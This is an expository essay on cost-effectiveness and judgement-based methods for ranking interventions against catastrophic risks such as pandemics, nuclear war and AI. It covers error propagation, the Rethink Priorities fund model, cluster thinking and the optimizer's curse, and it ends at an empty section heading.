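# Qualitative and scenario-based methods for comparing interventions against catastrophic risks

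## The comparison problem and what counts as a robust answer

A global catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event that would seriously harm human civilization worldwide. Common examples are nuclear war, pandemics, a collapse of the food supply and a loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments and philanthropic funders pay for work that might make such events less likely or less damaging. They cannot pay for all of it, so they must choose between interventions (specific projects, policies or grants), which often address different catastrophes.

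Some methods for making that choice are cost-effectiveness models, which calculate the expected benefit of an intervention per unit of money. Others rely more openly on judgement: expert panels, scoring, pairwise comparisons, and scenarios, which are descriptions of possible futures used to examine decisions. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, reduce the task to four questions: what the risks are, how big they are, what actions can reduce them, and by how much. There is often almost no data for answering the last question. The United States expected to spend nearly $13 billion on health security in 2017, yet Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, knew of no quantitative assessment of how much that spending had lowered the chance of a pandemic or a biological attack.

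Four hypothetical options make the problem easier to handle:

- P is a government AI crisis-response team, ready to act when an AI system causes or threatens serious harm.
- Q is a stock of protective equipment that works against any pathogen, including one nobody has seen before.
- R is a resilient-food pilot, which tries out ways of producing food when smoke or ash blocks the sun.
- S is a shared warning and coordination centre, which watches for several kinds of catastrophe and connects the governments that would respond.

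All numbers attached to these options, here and in later examples, are invented.

### Why the usual evidence is missing

A health ministry can try two malaria programmes in different districts and count the deaths, but nobody can test P this way. The astronomer Carl Sagan remarked that the global consequences of nuclear war were not open to experimental verification, "or at least, not more than once". Waiting to see what happens also helps very little. Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, a critique of quantitative risk assessment in engineering, give the example of a plant whose analysts predict one accident in a million years. Forty years without an accident is negligible evidence that they were right. Similarly, if a government set up P and ten years passed without a catastrophe, the team might have worked, but the result would fit equally well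 if it had never been needed.

Modern global civilization has never collapsed, so history offers few precedents. *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum 2019) also describes an observation selection effect. If a sufficiently bad catastrophe had happened, there might be nobody left to record it, so the absence of one from the record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Analysts turn to near misses instead. Baum's group compiled 60 incidents that may have threatened to become nuclear war, from the 1946 Azerbaijan crisis to the false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018. The incidents are hard to convert into a probability because scholars disagree about how close each one came to war. For the Hawaii alert to start a war, someone with launch authority would have had to receive and act on it within 38 minutes, and there is no sign that anyone came near to doing so.

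Indirect effects can change whether an intervention reduces or increases overall risk. Nuclear power reduces the risk from global warming by displacing fossil fuels, but it may raise the risk of nuclear war by helping weapons to spread. Nuclear disarmament would probably make a major war less severe, but if deterrence works it might also make one more likely. Baum argues that such trade-offs must be quantified, because the answer depends on the relative size of the two effects. Quantification is less necessary when all the side effects are favourable. R could help after a nuclear war, an asteroid impact or a volcanic eruption, because each can block sunlight, so a funder can favour R without first settling which of the three is most probable.

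The interventions' effects are also measured in different units. P is supposed to lower the chance of a catastrophe. R lowers the number of people who starve after a war or an eruption, without changing the chance of either, while S mostly gives people more time. Brobin (2026), in *What Are Other Ways of Comparing Interventions and Cause Areas?*, a short forum post, notes that cost-benefit analyses tend to count only one effect. His example is a citizens' initiative on farm animals, which may change the law, raise awareness and build a movement. One remedy is to convert everything into money. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) defends this because people otherwise cannot compare catastrophic risks with the other claims on a budget. It also concedes that most studies in the area rely on heavy assumptions, simulations or specialist opinion because there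 are no historical frequencies.

### The basic formula

Cost-effectiveness models in this field mostly share one piece of arithmetic:

benefit per dollar = (risk × proportional reduction × value at stake) / cost

Risk is the probability of the catastrophe over some period if nobody funds the option. Proportional reduction is the share of that risk the option would remove. The value at stake is what the catastrophe would destroy, measured in lives, years of life or money.

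Suppose a pandemic that kills 100 million people has a 2% chance of occurring in the next twenty years, and Q would remove one hundredth of that chance for $100 million. The expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.01 × 100,000,000 = 20,000 lives saved, or one life for every $5,000. For an option like R, the reduction applies to the death toll instead of the probability, but the multiplication is the same.

Published methods for comparing interventions combine similar terms in different ways. *The economic impact of a bioterrorist attack* treats preparedness as insurance, with a fair premium equal to the reduction in the probability of loss times the value of the avoidable loss. The avoidable loss excludes deaths that would occur even if treatment began on the day of the attack. Baum and Barrett multiply the reduction in the probability of catastrophe by its severity, then divide by the cost of the action.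 If all catastrophes are assumed to be equally severe, severity cancels out of any comparison and nobody has to put a value on the end of civilization. They admit that this assumption ignores real differences between catastrophes. Millett and Snyder-Beattie divide cost by benefit to get a cost per year of life saved, C/(N × L × R), where C is the cost, N the number of events expected in a century, L the life-years lost in each and R the proportional reduction in risk.

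A funder can spend a budget on several options, so ranking them one at a time by ratio may not identify the best set. Baum and Barrett compare this problem to packing a knapsack, where one large, valuable item may leave no room for several smaller ones that are worth more together. If S had the best ratio but cost $80 million of a $100 million budget, a funder might do better with two cheaper options.

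### Ranking risks and ranking interventions

Lists of the gravest threats don't show which interventions to fund, because a larger risk may be harder to reduce. Suppose an AI catastrophe would also kill 100 million people but has a 10% chance of occurring, five times the chance of the pandemic. Suppose also that P, which costs the same $100 million as Q, would remove one thousandth of that risk. By the formula, P would save 0.1 × 0.001 × 100,000,000 = 10,000 lives in expectation, half as many as Q, because the AI risk is harder to reduce.

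Experts judge some AI risks to be more reducible than others. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, an anonymous survey in several rounds in which participants see each other's reasons and may revise their answers. Its 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would have catastrophic outcomes by 2030, first under business as usual and then assuming pragmatic, cost-effective efforts by governments and organizations. They estimated that such efforts would lower the risk from dangerous AI capabilities by ten percentage points, to 12%, and the risk from competitive dynamics by ten points, to 7%. Because the second risk was smaller to begin with, the same drop removed nearly 60% of its probability, compared with about 45% for the first. The estimate for environmental harm fell less and also ended at 12%. The study notes that part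 of this pattern may be arithmetical, since a risk that starts high has further to fall. The experts were also judging a broad bundle of efforts with no stated cost, so their answers help show how reducible a risk is but can't be used to rank two grants.

### Ordinary risk and deep uncertainty

The formula works best on ordinary risks, where analysts agree on how the system behaves and can defend a probability for each outcome. Among global catastrophes, asteroid impacts come closest to this. Their mechanics are Newtonian, past impacts left a record, and astronomers have surveyed the objects now in the solar system. Baum and Barrett describe a calculation that combined the diameter, speed, angle and density of possible asteroids. It attributed most of the danger of a 200-megaton collision to objects between 300 metres and one kilometre across, smaller than researchers had previously thought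 dangerous. But Baum and Barrett add that nobody knows how such a collision would affect human society in the long run.

Most of the other cases involve deep uncertainty, meaning that analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses the same three parts, and option P involves disputes about all three. Whether an AI catastrophe would unfold over months, giving a response team time to act, or within hours is a dispute about the model. Whether the risk is 10% or 0.1% is a dispute about probability. The third dispute, about value, is over what to count. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that extinction would mean losing the lives of 10 billion people in every year for the next 1.6 million years, and when they discount the future at 1% to 5% a year, the benefit of preventing it falls by a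 factor of roughly 1,000 to 100,000.

Putting a wider range of probabilities into the formula addresses the second dispute but does not resolve the other two. For climate policy, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) also varies the structure of the economic models, as well as the numbers in them. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, thinks the usual reliance on prediction can undermine trust and hinder good decisions in these conditions. Some decisions can still be made. Baum gives the example of switching off the light on leaving a room, which takes almost no effort, saves money and very slightly reduces global warming, so we can see that it is worth doing without knowing the probability of climate catastrophe. Choosing between P and Q is harder because the $100 million spent on one could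 be spent on the other.

### Words, scores and quantities

Methods also differ in the kind of answer they produce. NIST's *Measurements for Information Security* (2020), a glossary from the US standards agency, separates three kinds of assessment. A qualitative assessment uses categories without numbers, such as "high" and "low". A quantitative one uses numbers that keep their meaning and proportions outside the exercise, so 20,000 lives is twice 10,000 lives wherever the figures appear. A semi-quantitative one uses bins, scales or representative numbers that have meaning only in their own context. If a panel gives Q four points out of five and P two, it has ranked Q higher but has not found that Q does twice as much good, and another panel's four may mean something else.

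A quantitative answer in this sense can still be badly wrong, and so can a qualitative one. Rae and colleagues believe that many of the flaws they list in quantitative risk assessment are probably just as common in qualitative assessment. An analyst who forgets that human operators make mistakes, for instance, will get the wrong answer with either method.

### Four tests of a robust conclusion

A robust conclusion is a ranking or choice that stays the same under reasonable changes of assumptions, assessors and methods and, where it can be checked, is borne out by events.

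The first is stability when assumptions change. "Q beats P" fails this test because the two options would tie if P removed two thousandths of the AI risk instead of one, and P would win if it removed more. No one has evidence precise enough to tell those figures apart. Real analyses can do better. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk of extinction from biological weapons in three ways, and under each of them reducing that risk was at least 100 times more cost-effective than reducing smaller biological attacks. However, all three calculations assume that the same spending would cut extinction risk by 1%, a figure they chose and did not measure. Their second claim, that reducing extinction risk also beats ordinary healthcare at about $100,000 per year of healthy life, held under all three estimates only when future generations counted in full. With discounting, it held only under the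 highest estimate. Aven, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Analysis Foundations*, note more generally that a robustness analysis reflects what its analysts already believe and can leave out the surprise that matters.

The second test is whether independent assessors agree. Risk analysts call this reliability, meaning that repeating an analysis should give much the same result. Rae and colleagues review benchmark exercises in which several teams received the same data on an industrial plant and estimated the likelihood of civilian deaths from a gas release. The teams' estimates commonly differed by more than three orders of magnitude, and sometimes by six. The teams could choose their own techniques, so the spread reflects method as well as judgement, but a funder who had hired only one team would not have known that other teams' estimates differed so much.

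Something similar happened with a catastrophic risk. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, recounts how Lipsitch and Inglesby used records of laboratory infections to estimate a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic per laboratory per year. Fouchier, who ran such experiments, started with the same data and estimated one pandemic every 33 billion years. He was allowing for the special precautions in his own work, so the two estimates do not measure quite the same thing, but the precautions would have to be extraordinarily good to explain such a large gap. Agreement would have proved less than this disagreement did, because assessors who share a mistaken assumption can agree and all be wrong.

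The third test is whether different methods reach the same conclusion. Cooke, in an introduction to risk studies for forecasters, reports that people who use such tools to explore the future seldom rely on one alone and are more confident when several converge. How much confidence agreement adds should depend on how independent the methods are. If a cost-effectiveness model and a scoring exercise both favour Q but take their figures from the same five experts, the second result adds little. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three risk estimates have different origins: an informal survey at a conference, an assessment of laboratory accidents, and an extrapolation from the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks. The resulting costs range from 12.5 cents to $1,600 per year of life, but all three estimates give the same ranking. The ranking may be enough for a funder choosing between two biosecurity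 programmes, but not for one deciding how much to spend on biosecurity.

The last test, checking forecasts against outcomes, is the most convincing and the hardest to run. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that nobody can yet score forecasts of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, because no such forecast has resolved. Shorter-term forecasts can be scored. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some of them experts on particular risks and others "superforecasters" with a proven record of accuracy, to forecast threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Its companion post, *What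 did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more.

Results like these are useful, especially to a funder who was about to rely on one of the groups, but they don't settle the choice between P and Q. Skill at answering questions about the next three years may not carry over to vaguer questions about the next thirty, and a good forecast of a danger doesn't establish what a particular $100 million would do about it. Methods that make no definite prediction are even harder to score, and Cooke calls the rigorous evaluation of foresight tools a major research gap. For many methods, the evidence therefore covers only one or two of the four tests, and we can call a conclusion robust only to the extent that it has been tested.

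## What cost-effectiveness models find when they compare catastrophic risks

A funder who chooses between interventions without calculating still makes implicit estimates. Funding P (the AI response team) ahead of Q (the protective equipment) makes sense only if the funder has some belief about how likely an AI catastrophe is, how much a response team could do about it, and how that compares with what the equipment would do in a pandemic. Advocates of cost-effectiveness models want those beliefs written down. Rethink Priorities (2026), a research organization in effective altruism (a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good), made this argument in May when it launched a fund that divides donations among catastrophic risks, global health and animal welfare. It conceded that models leave things out, but saw little reason to think that "the implicit models running in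 someone's head" do any better.

An explicit model also has practical advantages. It uses numbers in place of words like "unlikely", which can mean a 1% chance of success or a 0.001% chance, a difference that makes one option worth a thousand times as much as an otherwise identical one. Two people who disagree about a ranking can trace the disagreement to a particular input, change it, and see whether the ranking changes. Outsiders can also catch mistakes that they couldn't find in a hunch. In the comments under Rethink Priorities' *Cross cause fund our first distribution round*, a reader asked how staff had arrived at a range of 3.6 to 22 hens helped per dollar by one group's campaigns. Laura Duffy, who works on the model, checked it and found that the upper figure should have been 29.

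Modelling also doesn't have to improve decisions by much to pay for itself. A million-dollar model that guides $500 million of spending would need to improve that spending by 0.2%, which is a low bar if some options are ten or a hundred times better than others. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* overstates the point. It argues that a 0.001% improvement could justify spending a million dollars on a model when hundreds of millions are at stake, but 0.001% of $500 million is only $5,000.

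### From fund estimates to an allocation

The new fund's model is the most ambitious recent attempt to compare catastrophic risks with other philanthropic causes on one scale. (Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, abandoned its own absolute scale.) The model compares eight existing grant-making funds instead of individual projects. Three work on catastrophic risks: Sentinel Bio on biosecurity, and the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy's separate funds for nuclear weapons and advanced AI. Two work on global health, including the charity evaluator GiveWell's All Grants Fund, and three work on animal welfare.

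Rethink Priorities staff first estimate how much good an extra dollar does in each fund today, and how quickly that falls as the fund receives more money. They ask the funds for data where they can, and otherwise use existing research, expert views and their own estimates. Simulations then turn these inputs into a range of possible results. The results are in different units: years of human life for the catastrophic-risk funds, years of suffering avoided for the animal funds, and a mixture of life-years, illness and income for global health.

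Even a fairly well-documented input, such as the number of hens affected per dollar, requires a lot of judgement. Duffy averaged two estimates. An independent evaluator's was 2 to 44 hens per dollar. The campaign group's own was 2 hens per dollar, which she multiplied by 6 to 15 because the campaigns had sped up reforms, then cut by 70% because new money probably achieves less than past money did. She called the 70% a rough guess. The estimates for the catastrophic-risk funds also assume that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and that, if it survives, the risk of extinction will drop to a lower level. Duffy lists this assumption as a weakness, since the risk might stay flat or rise and fall many times.

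The model then sorts each fund's results into a grid. Its six columns are time periods, from the first five years to everything beyond 500 years. Its eight rows are attitudes to risk. The row at one end uses plain expected value, the average over all simulated outcomes. Other rows discount the most optimistic outcomes or give extra weight to doing harm.

Next come the worldviews. A worldview is a bundle of moral and empirical assumptions and an attitude to risk. In this model it picks one row of the grid, gives each period a weight between 0 and 1, and sets moral weights, such as how much a year of a chicken's suffering counts against a year of human life. It may also discount everything except AI work, to allow for the chance that AI upends the world in which the other projects were supposed to operate. Each effect of a fund then gets a score:

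score = moral weight × sum over periods of (value in the period × weight of the period)

A fund's total score is the sum of the scores for its effects. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives an example with illustrative inputs. GiveWell's life-saving effect has values of 11,706, 910, 325 and 65 in the first four periods and zero after that. With period weights of 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.70, it scores about 12,900, and GiveWell's other effects bring its total to about 20,000. Sentinel Bio scores about 10³¹ because the model counts all the human life that would follow, on the order of 10³² years, as a benefit of preventing extinction. Even with a weight of only 0.10 on the last period, Sentinel Bio's score remains far larger than GiveWell's.

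Finally, the model uses the scores to divide a budget among funds. Rethink Priorities used 14 worldviews at launch and gave each a credence, a number for how strongly its staff believe it. It then applied nine methods for reconciling the worldviews. Each method allocated an assumed $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score as it received money. The recommended allocation was a weighted average of the nine results.

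According to Chris Leong, a commenter, the split dated 18 May 2026 gave 46% to animal welfare, which left 54% for catastrophic risks and global health together. Leong thought the animal welfare share was far too high given the pace of AI. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities defended the allocation in reply without disputing the figure. The organization has since distributed a first round of more than $700,000 and kept revising the model. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* now describes six reconciliation methods instead of nine. It also has separate factors for the chance that an effect fades with time and the chance that nobody can tell whether the effect is good or bad.

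### What moves the allocation

In May, Duffy said that a detailed sensitivity analysis would follow soon. In mid-November it was still in preparation, according to the fund's list of questions and answers. The worked examples and the staff's replies to readers already show which assumptions affect the results most. The weight given to benefits more than 500 years away has the largest effect.

In the example above that weight is 0.10. Cutting it a millionfold would leave Sentinel Bio far ahead of GiveWell. It would have to fall to about 2 × 10⁻²⁸ before the far future contributed only as much as GiveWell's whole score. Under a worldview that uses plain expected value, the result therefore depends almost entirely on whether the far future counts at all. Duffy confirmed to a reader that any weight meaningfully above zero gives the catastrophic-risk funds very large scores. These funds don't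 receive the whole budget because five of the 14 worldviews, which together hold 30% of the credence, give no weight to anything more than a century away, and some of the others are risk-averse.

Attitude to risk matters just as much. One "upside-skeptical" attitude counts every simulated outcome in full up to the 97.5th percentile, then reduces the weight quickly, to 1% at the 99th percentile and zero at the 99.9th. With nothing else changed, the example scores become:

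| Fund | Plain expected value | Top outcomes discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio (biosecurity) | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

Under this attitude, the estimated value of all three catastrophic-risk funds goes from enormously positive to enormously negative, while GiveWell's falls by about 1%. Part of the reason is that this attitude means ignoring the best outcomes while still giving full weight to simulations in which work on catastrophic risks backfires. Distrusting extreme results in both directions might give a much less alarming answer. Rethink Priorities accepts that the 97.5% threshold is a judgement call and that another threshold would have given different results.

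The method of reconciling worldviews can matter more than the credences assigned to them. Suppose a funder with $10 million gives 80% credence to the upside-skeptical view and 20% to plain expected value. If the funder divides the money between the views in proportion to its credence in each, GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio $2 million. If the funder instead averages the scores, weighted by credence, Sentinel Bio gets everything, because a fifth of 10³¹ is still far larger than any score in the tens of thousands. Rethink Priorities' *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* concludes more generally that such methods give profoundly different results even when the beliefs and the facts are the same.

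When a model divides the budget among worldviews according to the funder's credence in each, the recommended allocation can just reproduce those credences. In the last of Rethink Priorities' examples, the funder gives 45% credence to a worldview focused on humanity's far future, 40% to one focused on animals and 15% to one that favours GiveWell. The recommended allocation has the same percentages for catastrophic risks, animals and GiveWell respectively. The cost-effectiveness data affect only the choice of funds within each share. The May allocation averaged nine methods, so it wasn't this mechanical, but Rethink Priorities says that beliefs about animals, risk and the unknowability of the far future matter at least as much as cost-effectiveness.

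Some weakly supported inputs have little effect on the results. Davis based the 40% discount for AI disruption on his own judgement and on informally asking several people, some of them at AI laboratories. He reports that raising it to 90% barely changes the share for animals and sends little extra to AI safety. It slightly lowers the total for catastrophic risks, probably because the discount also applies to biosecurity and nuclear work.

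The division among the three catastrophic-risk funds is the part of the allocation most relevant to choosing between options like P and Q. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* gives this split lower confidence than the rest, since it depends on how the total risk of extinction divides between AI, pathogens and nuclear war. According to the methodology page, small changes in those shares can shift significant portions of the allocation. The ranking is therefore unstable, and nobody can yet check whether independent assessors would agree with it, because no other group has built a comparable model. When one critic worried that the team leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risks, Davis replied that he wished another group would build one.

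### Resilient foods against AGI safety

A narrower model can compare a particular pair of options in more detail. In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes Compared to Artificial General Intelligence Safety* (2022), David Denkenberger and colleagues compared something close to option R (the resilient-food pilot) with research on making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. They judged both by how much they improve humanity's long-term future. Feeding people through a collapse of agriculture does this by making it less likely that civilization collapses and never recovers.

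Denkenberger and colleagues used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each uncertain input from a range, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The inputs include the chance of an agricultural catastrophe, the chance that it would do lasting damage, and how far spending on food research would reduce that damage. They built two versions. One took some of its inputs from a survey of researchers who study global catastrophic risks, and the other used one author's estimates.

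| Version | Resilient foods better, for the next dollar | Resilient foods better, for the 100 millionth dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Partly from the survey | about 99% | about 86% |
| One author's estimates | about 99% | about 95% |

The result is robust within the model. It reversed only when the three to five most important inputs were all set to their pessimistic extremes at the same time. But each percentage is the share of simulated cases in which resilient foods came out ahead, so it depends on the range of estimates the experts supplied. If they were all too hopeful about what food research can do, the 99% figure would reflect that mistake. The agreement between the two versions of the model is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share a structure. Denkenberger also co-founded an organization that works on resilient foods. The paper acknowledges much of this, and says that uncertainty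 about the model itself significantly reduces the authors' overall confidence. AGI has also come much closer since 2022, so a funder would need to redo the AGI side of the comparison before using it.

### What an ordinary cost-benefit test can settle

Governments usually ask whether a programme is worth its cost to the people who pay for it, which is an easier question than the one philanthropists ask. Most of the studies covered in the 2025 review *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* use rough inputs, but these can be enough when benefits and costs differ widely.

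In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley (2023) set aside the far future and apply the cost-benefit test that the American government already uses for regulations. They estimate that the United States could lower the risk of an existential catastrophe (one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects) by at least 0.1 percentage points over a decade, for at most $400 billion. If the catastrophe would kill all 330 million or so Americans, that reduction saves 330,000 lives in expectation, at about $1.2 million each. American agencies commonly value a statistical life at around $10 million, so the spending would pass the test even if it achieved only an eighth of the reduction.

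The argument requires no view about animals, people who might live in a thousand years, or how to reconcile moral theories, so it can persuade people who would reject most of Rethink Priorities' 14 worldviews. But it relies on the estimate of a tenth of a percentage point, which is a judgement about a whole package of measures that nobody has tried. If the true figure were a hundredth as large, the package would not be worth its cost.

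The test also doesn't rank the measures inside the package. P and Q might both be worth their cost, but a government with $100 million would still have to pick one. Some measures, such as refuges in which a few people could survive and rebuild, would do little for today's taxpayers but a lot for their distant descendants. Shulman and Thornley suggest that for these measures, governments add whatever citizens would willingly pay for the sake of future generations, which they expect to be a modest sum.

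### How errors accumulate

All these models multiply uncertain factors together, so the uncertainty in each factor carries into the result. Suppose an analyst has a best guess for each of the three factors on the top line of the basic formula (risk, proportional reduction and value at stake) and is 90% sure that each true value lies between one tenth of the guess and ten times the guess. That range is not especially pessimistic for questions in this field. Suppose also that the errors are independent and lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of each factor follows a bell curve, so a guess is as likely to be five times too high as five times too low.

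On the logarithmic scale, each factor has a standard deviation of ln 10 / 1.645, or about 1.40. The variances of independent errors add, so the product has a standard deviation of 1.40 × √3, or about 2.42. Its 90% range runs from 1/54 of the median to 54 times the median, since e^(1.645 × 2.42) is about 54. Multiplying the three ranges directly would give a factor of 1,000 either way, which is too wide because independent errors usually offset each other to some extent. The factor would be 1,000 if the errors were perfectly correlated, as they might be if one overly optimistic person made all three guesses.

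The mean of the product is e^(2.42²/2), or about 19 times its median. The true value has only about an 11% chance of exceeding that mean, and the top 1% of outcomes account for more than half of it. An expected value calculated this way therefore depends largely on outcomes the analyst considers very improbable.

If two options each have this much uncertainty, the logarithm of the ratio of their benefits has a standard deviation of 2.42 × √2, or about 3.43. An option with five times the median benefit of the other is therefore better with a probability of only about 68%. The funder would need a median advantage of about 280 times to be 95% sure of picking the better option. Comparisons within a single field are easier, because options that address the same catastrophe share some of their errors. If the two options have the same risk and the same value at stake, those errors cancel, and the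 fivefold advantage gives a probability of about 79%.

The first option still has five times the mean of the second, so a funder who wants the most expected benefit should choose it. Some analysts would first shrink such uncertain estimates towards a prior expectation, which makes extreme values less extreme.

Rethink Priorities encountered this problem with its 2023 model, the predecessor of its current one. That model drew 150,000 samples from each input. When the staff allowed for a long future, the average value of work against existential risks switched between positive and negative from one run to the next, and it stabilized only after billions of samples. Nearly all of the value depended on how long humanity would last and how fast it would spread through space. The model also treated its inputs as independent. The staff warned that this assumption could be decisive, because the expected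 value of interventions might be massively negative if they are more likely to backfire in futures where humanity spreads quickly. They judged the model inadequate for definitive comparisons and recommended using it to explore how assumptions affect results.

The same arithmetic applies to a grant committee that doesn't write down its estimates. Its members also combine guesses about risk, effect and value, each perhaps wrong by a factor of ten, and they cannot tell whether the option they prefer has a 68% or a 95% chance of being the better one.

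### When it pays to find out more

A funder that has written down its uncertainty can calculate the value of reducing it. Anthony Barrett's *Value of GCR Information* (2017) adapts a standard tool of decision analysis, the expected value of perfect information. This is the difference between the benefit a funder could expect if it learned the truth before choosing and the benefit it can expect if it chooses now. Barrett illustrates the method with asteroids, extinct comets and nuclear war. He measures the gain through the cost-effectiveness of reducing risk, which avoids putting a price on each life.

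Suppose Q would save 20,000 lives in expectation for $100 million, as before. P costs the same, and there is a 75% chance that it would save 10,000 lives and a 25% chance that it would save 40,000. P would save 17,500 on average, so a funder who must choose today should pick Q. If a study could first show which figure for P is right, the funder would pick Q three times in four and P otherwise, for an average of 0.75 × 20,000 + 0.25 × 40,000 = 25,000 lives. If benefits scale with spending, the funder could spend up to $20 million of its $100 million on the study and still expect to save at least as many lives as by funding Q at once.

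Real studies give imperfect answers, so $20 million is an upper limit. A study is worth nothing if no possible answer would change the decision. If P's better figure were 19,000 instead of 40,000, the funder would choose Q whatever the study found, even if P remained very uncertain. In the Rethink Priorities allocation, Davis could more than double the AI discount without much effect, so the same reasoning favours research on how extinction risk divides between AI, pathogens and nuclear war over further work on the discount.

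## Arguments for and against trusting a single estimate

A funder who has built a cost-effectiveness model still has to decide how much to rely on it. If the model shows intervention P saving ten times as many lives per dollar as intervention Q, the funder can simply fund P, or it can treat the figure as one piece of evidence among several and perhaps fund Q. Some people who have spent years making such estimates defend the second approach, though it may look like a refusal to follow the argument.

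### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, defended cluster thinking in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). Sequence thinking means breaking a decision into questions, making a best guess on each, and accepting whatever conclusion the guesses imply. Cluster thinking means considering the decision from several perspectives, noting what each would recommend, and weighing the recommendations by how robust each perspective seems. An explicit calculation can be one of the perspectives, but if it is very uncertain it gets limited weight, however large its result.

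Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one whose research might improve the odds of humanity colonizing space. His sequence thinker estimates the lives each saves per dollar, then discounts both estimates. The vaccination estimate is halved for optimistic evidence and halved again for doubts about the organization. The space estimate is cut by 95% for speculative inputs, 75% for doubts about the organization, 80% for less favourable expert opinion and another 95% for the weaker record of similar charities. Together, these discounts leave a quarter of the first estimate and 1/8,000 of the second. The space charity still wins if its raw estimate was more than 2,000 times larger, and estimates that count the far future often exceed that by many orders of magnitude. From the same facts, the cluster thinker picks vaccination, because several signs that favour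 it are more reliable than the one shaky calculation favouring space research.

One reason to expect better decisions from combining several lines of reasoning is that a long chain of reasoning can fail at any step. The economist Robin Hanson based his case for having one's body frozen after death on ten propositions, each of which he thought 50% to 80% likely. The probability that all ten are true is then between about 0.1% and 11%. If just one of them should have been given a probability of 1 in 100,000, that result is too high by a factor of at least 50,000. Karnofsky thinks such mistakes usually make unusual plans look better than they are, because the analyst has overlooked something that must go right. He adds that good forecasting systems combine several models and don't let one dominate. If one model's output differed from the rest by a factor of ten billion, the system's designers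 would look for a coding error.

The comparison with forecasting systems is weaker for catastrophes. Forecasters can check which of their models have done well and weight them accordingly. Nobody has tested how well considerations such as "experts favour this" or "projects like this usually fail" predict which interventions will prevent the end of civilization, so the weights assigned to them in a cluster are also guesses.

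Cluster thinking also tends to favour convention. Karnofsky includes a "regression to normality", which requires more robust support for stranger conclusions, and he admits that this can encourage conformity with very bad beliefs. He resisted some ideas about the most worrying catastrophic risks because they seemed to rest on naive chains of logic, but later came to think them extremely important. He thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, even more than it needs cluster thinking. Sequence thinking generates unconventional ideas, corrects people's insensitivity to scale and exposes each step to criticism, whereas a good cluster thinker may be unable to explain a sound decision. So he uses sequence thinking to investigate and cluster thinking to make the final choice. The two agree when the calculation is robust enough to outweigh everything else.

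### A formula for limited weight

Limiting the weight of a perspective can seem like a way to ignore inconvenient results. Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, tries to show that it follows from ordinary reasoning about error. Suppose model i gives an option the expected value eᵢ, and its author thinks a better-informed version of the model would give a figure scattered around eᵢ with standard deviation uᵢ. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, a standard way of combining the models gives:

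combined estimate = Σ(eᵢ / uᵢ²) / Σ(1 / uᵢ²)

Suppose a detailed model estimates that P would save 100,000 lives, give or take 100,000, while experience with new government units suggests 5,000, give or take 5,000. The second figure gets 400 times the weight of the first, and the combined estimate is about 5,240. If the detailed model's estimate were instead a million lives, give or take a million, the combined estimate would fall to about 5,025, because the larger estimate is also more uncertain and so gets much less weight.

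This is Karnofsky's answer to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises in return a benefit so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify handing the wallet over. Karnofsky would gladly pay a dollar for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, however big N is, but not for a stranger's word that such a chance exists.

The result depends on the shape of the probability distributions. Extreme outcomes quickly become negligible under bell curves, but they can dominate the average when the tails are fatter. Karnofsky uses medians in his own example because the means came out unrealistically high. A funder who wants to maximize expected value cares about the mean, though, so the formula doesn't fully resolve Pascal's mugging.

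### The optimizer's curse

Even a funder who doesn't favor cluster thinking has a reason to distrust the highest estimate in a ranking. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than estimated, even when every estimate is unbiased, because estimates that are too high are more likely to rank first.

The effect is large when the options are similar and the estimates rough. Suppose three options are equally good, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of one power of ten. The highest of the three errors averages 0.85 powers of ten, so the winner typically looks about seven times better than it is. With ten options, the average rises to 1.54 and the winner looks about 35 times better. The curse also favours speculative options. If half the estimates are careful and half are wild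 guesses, the highest estimate is more likely to be a wild guess, even if the options behind the guesses are no better.

The expected disappointment is smaller when one option really is much better than the others. Smith and Winkler confirmed this pattern in a 2007 correction, which they issued after finding an error in the simulation behind some of their published numbers.

### Correcting the estimates

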